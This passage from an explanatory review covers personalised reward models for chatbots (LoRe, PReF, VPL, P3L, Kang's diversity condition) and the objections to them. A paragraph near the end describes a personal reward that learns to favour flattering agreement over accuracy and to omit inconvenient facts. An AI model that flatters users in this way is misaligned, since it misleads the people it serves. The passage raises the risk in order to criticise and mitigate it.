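LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for about four choices per person. This may be because PRISM's participants have more varied tastes than OpenAI's screened annotators, but differences in how well the two models trained could also contribute. Giving each participant someone else's weights would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy stayed near 71%, the gain wouldn't come from learning individual preferences. LoRe's accuracy did rise as new users made more choices, which suggests that at least some of the gain comes from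 learning their preferences.

Other comparisons rank the methods differently. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, answers selected with VPL after ten choices beat the original model's 80% of the time, compared with 83% for PReF and 59% for PAL. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, notes that other researchers have found cases where shared rewards match or beat personal ones, both in predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting answers.

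The most direct evidence that people like the results is a test of PReF with 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices to teach the model their preferences, then 15 more between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised version of it. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is encouraging because PReF had learned its basis rewards entirely from simulated users. However, most people might have liked some of the changes, and the study didn't compare the personalised answers with answers tailored to somebody else.

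PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of answers. The PRISM dataset doesn't provide this, so the researchers had language models play the participants and add about 50 judgements per prompt. In these simulated judgements, PReF's answers beat the unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five choices, while answers based on the participants' own written instructions won 61.9% of the time. This comparison is worth repeating with real people, because asking users what they want is the obvious alternative to inferring it.

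### From a personal reward to a personal answer

A developer can use a personal reward to train a policy or to pick the best of several sampled answers while the chatbot is running, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) notes. With LoRe, a developer can also train one policy for each basis reward and blend the policies using the user's weights.

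*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) finds that models often produce a well-matched answer without any personal training. When the researchers used the evaluation measure itself to choose from a pool of sampled answers, the match with the user's own reference text kept improving as the pool grew. A leading reward model failed to pick out these answers, and scoring the pool with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as much compute as generating it.

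Reward models judged personalised answers poorly in other recent tests too. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain, and a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter version in all three domains. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several small reward models on people's ratings of personalised answers, but the models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings. However, these ratings combined the judgements of several annotators, who agreed only moderately. The paper suggests that users should ideally judge the answers themselves, as participants do in LoRe's test on PRISM.

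### Learning from choices without retraining

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give a transformer, the type of network behind language models, a person's past choices as part of its input. The network then predicts the next choice without any change to its parameters. In the version they analyse mathematically, the probability of choosing A over B is

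σ( average over past choices of c · Δ_pastᵀ U Δ_new ).

Each Δ is the difference between two answers' features, and U is a matrix learned from many people. The value of c is +1 if the person chose the first answer of the past pair and −1 otherwise. A new pair scores highly if it resembles past pairs in which the person chose the first answer.

Sun and colleagues prove that this network can remain wrong about some new people no matter how many choices it is given. Suppose two answers differ by 1 in a single quality, and a person gives that quality a weight θ. The average of c is then tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. A fixed multiplier that gives the right estimate for a weight of 1 would estimate a weight of 4 as about 2.1. With several qualities, this distortion can change their estimated relative weights, and therefore which answer the network predicts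 a person will choose.

The paper concludes that adapting to unseen people from binary choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", but its theorem covers only this simplified network. LoRe fits weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, which accounts for the curve and could recover both weights in the example from enough choices. However, a standard GPT-2 network had the same problem in simulations, where its accuracy was 92.5% for people like those in training and 69.4% for a different type.

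Sun and colleagues' remedy is to record how long people take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. In a standard model of decision-making,

reward gap = ½ × average of c / average response time.

This raised GPT-2's accuracy on the unfamiliar type to 87.5%. The guarantee requires averaging over many people with identical preferences, which is an awkward assumption for a method meant to serve individuals. The only test with real people used 42 participants' choices between foods. Response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar participants from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 past choices, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with four. Reading time would make response times harder to interpret for chatbot answers, and response time was a poor guide to strength of preference in ResponseRank's test on MultiPref.

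### How varied must the training users be?

The low-rank methods can only learn the shared qualities if the training users differ enough. Suppose every training user gives brevity and warmth equal weight, and the fitted model scores an answer 1 point too high on brevity and 1 point too low on warmth. The two errors cancel in everyone's reward, so these users' choices can't reveal them. But for a new user who gives brevity a weight of 0.9 and warmth 0.1, the predicted reward would be 0.8 too high.

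Kang makes this precise. Write λ for a user's list of weights, g for the errors in an answer's qualities, and G for the average of λλᵀ over users. The average squared error in users' rewards is then

gᵀ G g.

Kang's diversity condition requires this quantity, averaged over prompts and answers, to stay above zero for every alternative model that has almost the same user weights but recommends significantly worse answers. The condition always holds if G has full rank, meaning users' weights vary in as many independent directions as there are qualities. For two qualities, two users with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to give G full rank, but a million users who all have weights (0.5, 0.5) would not do so.

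Kang proves that if the diversity condition holds, a simple system that keeps refitting its model and acting on the result makes, on average, a limited number of mistakes that cause a loss, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the worst-case expected total loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Kang therefore calls diversity both sufficient and necessary. In a simulation with ten users and ten qualities, nearly all the mistakes came early.

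The claim that diversity is necessary is weaker than it looks. The theorem covers a fixed set of users, and an error that none of their choices can reveal leaves all their rewards unchanged, so it can't lead to bad recommendations for them. Kang also assumes that every user's best answer leads the others by some minimum margin and that the set of possible models is compact. Compactness rules out models that come ever closer to breaking the condition without reaching a limit in the set. Under these assumptions, the condition appears to hold automatically, so the lower bound would apply to no cases.

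Full rank matters more for newcomers, whom the theorem doesn't cover, because it ensures that the data can reveal any error in the shared qualities. The model may still learn some qualities slowly. If one user in a thousand cares about religious content, G can have full rank, but nearly all the information about that quality comes from a thousandth of the data.

### Learning from anonymous choices

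LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL all need to know which choices came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without this information. Its method, P3L, learns to control simulated robots and vehicles and has not yet been applied to language models.

P3L takes the difference between the chosen and the rejected behaviour in every comparison and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these differences vary most. It keeps both ends of each direction, since one user may want a faster car and another a slower one. A new user then makes some choices, and direction w_j gets a weight proportional to

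exp( average of log σ( w_j · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)) ) ),

where φ is a list of numbers describing a behaviour. Directions that predict the user's choices well therefore count for more. P3L adds up the weighted directions to get a personal reward and trains a policy on it.

The crowd's choices contribute less to finding these directions than the paper's title suggests. Reversing a choice flips the sign of a difference but leaves its size and axis unchanged, so the choices can affect the analysis only by shifting the average difference. If opposing preferences cancel out, P3L would find the same directions without the choices. The anonymous version also learns φ without using them.

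The hardest tests used a simulated kitchen, where each user wanted the robot to do one particular task, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle.

| Method | Accuracy at predicting choices, four tasks | Robot succeeds, two tasks | Robot succeeds, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 55% | 27% | 0% |
| VPL (with identities) | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| P3L, anonymous | 72% | 33% | 5% |
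| P3L, with identities | 78% | 83% | 66% |

Anonymous P3L predicted new users' choices much better than VPL, which Kalra and colleagues found prone to posterior collapse in long or complicated tasks. But with four tasks, a robot using anonymous P3L did what the user wanted only 5% of the time. P3L with identities was only six points more accurate at predicting choices, but the robot succeeded 66% of the time. Anonymous P3L did better on simpler tasks, such as one where a robot arm had to reach one of four targets. There it predicted 94% of the choices of users whose preferred target was missing from training, and earned more reward than VPL.

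### Objections to personal rewards

A few choices can easily mislead. Suppose someone prefers short answers but picks the shorter one only 75% of the time. After four choices, the majority correctly favours short answers 84% of the time, if ties are broken at random. For roughly one such person in six, personalisation would make the answers worse. After 15 choices, the majority is right 98% of the time, but the system has many preferences to learn for each person. A cautious system would start everyone at the population average and move away from it only as evidence accumulates, much as VPL's KL term encourages. This protects people with common tastes from mistaken personalisation, but makes people with unusual tastes wait longest for good answers.

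Some people will also be unlike anyone in the training data. LoRe and PAL represent each new user as a blend of existing patterns, so if every basis reward favours warmth, LoRe can't represent someone who dislikes it. PReF can, because it allows negative weights, but it can't represent a quality it never learned. A developer can recruit more varied training users. They can also hold back some of a new user's choices to check whether the personal reward predicts them better than the shared one. If it doesn't, the chatbot can use the shared reward and tell the user it has done so.

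Personal rewards raise privacy concerns because a few weights can reveal a lot about a person. Someone who consistently chooses replies that draw on faith is probably religious, even if they never mention it. Anonymous training data protects the people who supplied it, but a new user still has to reveal their preferences to get personalised answers. LoRe has an advantage because it keeps each person's weights separate from the shared model, so a company could store them on the user's own device or delete them without retraining anything. The conversations may still reveal more than the weights.

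A more serious worry is flattery. If a user tends to choose answers that agree with them, an accurate personal reward will favour agreement. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.3 for accuracy and 0.7 for agreement. A correct answer that contradicts the user then scores 0.3, and a false one that agrees scores 0.7. The user may not want this. PRISM participants asked for truthfulness more often than anything else, yet some picked the answer with the most errors. One reply is that developers should personalise only some qualities, such as tone and length, and hold accuracy to a fixed standard, like the floor Kazeev and Phan propose. This seems right for factual questions, but it wouldn't prevent flattery through emphasis, where every sentence is true but inconvenient facts are left out.

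Personalisation can also narrow what people see. If a chatbot learns that someone prefers one side's arguments and stops showing the other side's, the person's later choices can't reveal a change of mind, because the other side's arguments are no longer among the options. Occasionally offering more varied responses would help, as would letting users inspect and reset what the model has learned about them. On contested public questions, a developer could adapt the style to the user while still covering the range of reasonable views. Some users will find this annoying, which gives a company competing for their attention a reason to show them only the views they prefer.

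Even perfect personal rewards don't settle questions that need one answer for everyone. Helping with a dangerous request affects people other than the user, so the user's own reward is the wrong standard for deciding whether a chatbot should help. A report for a team needs one text, and a new user needs a default before making any choices. A developer can still combine personal rewards into a compromise, but faces the same problems as with group rewards.
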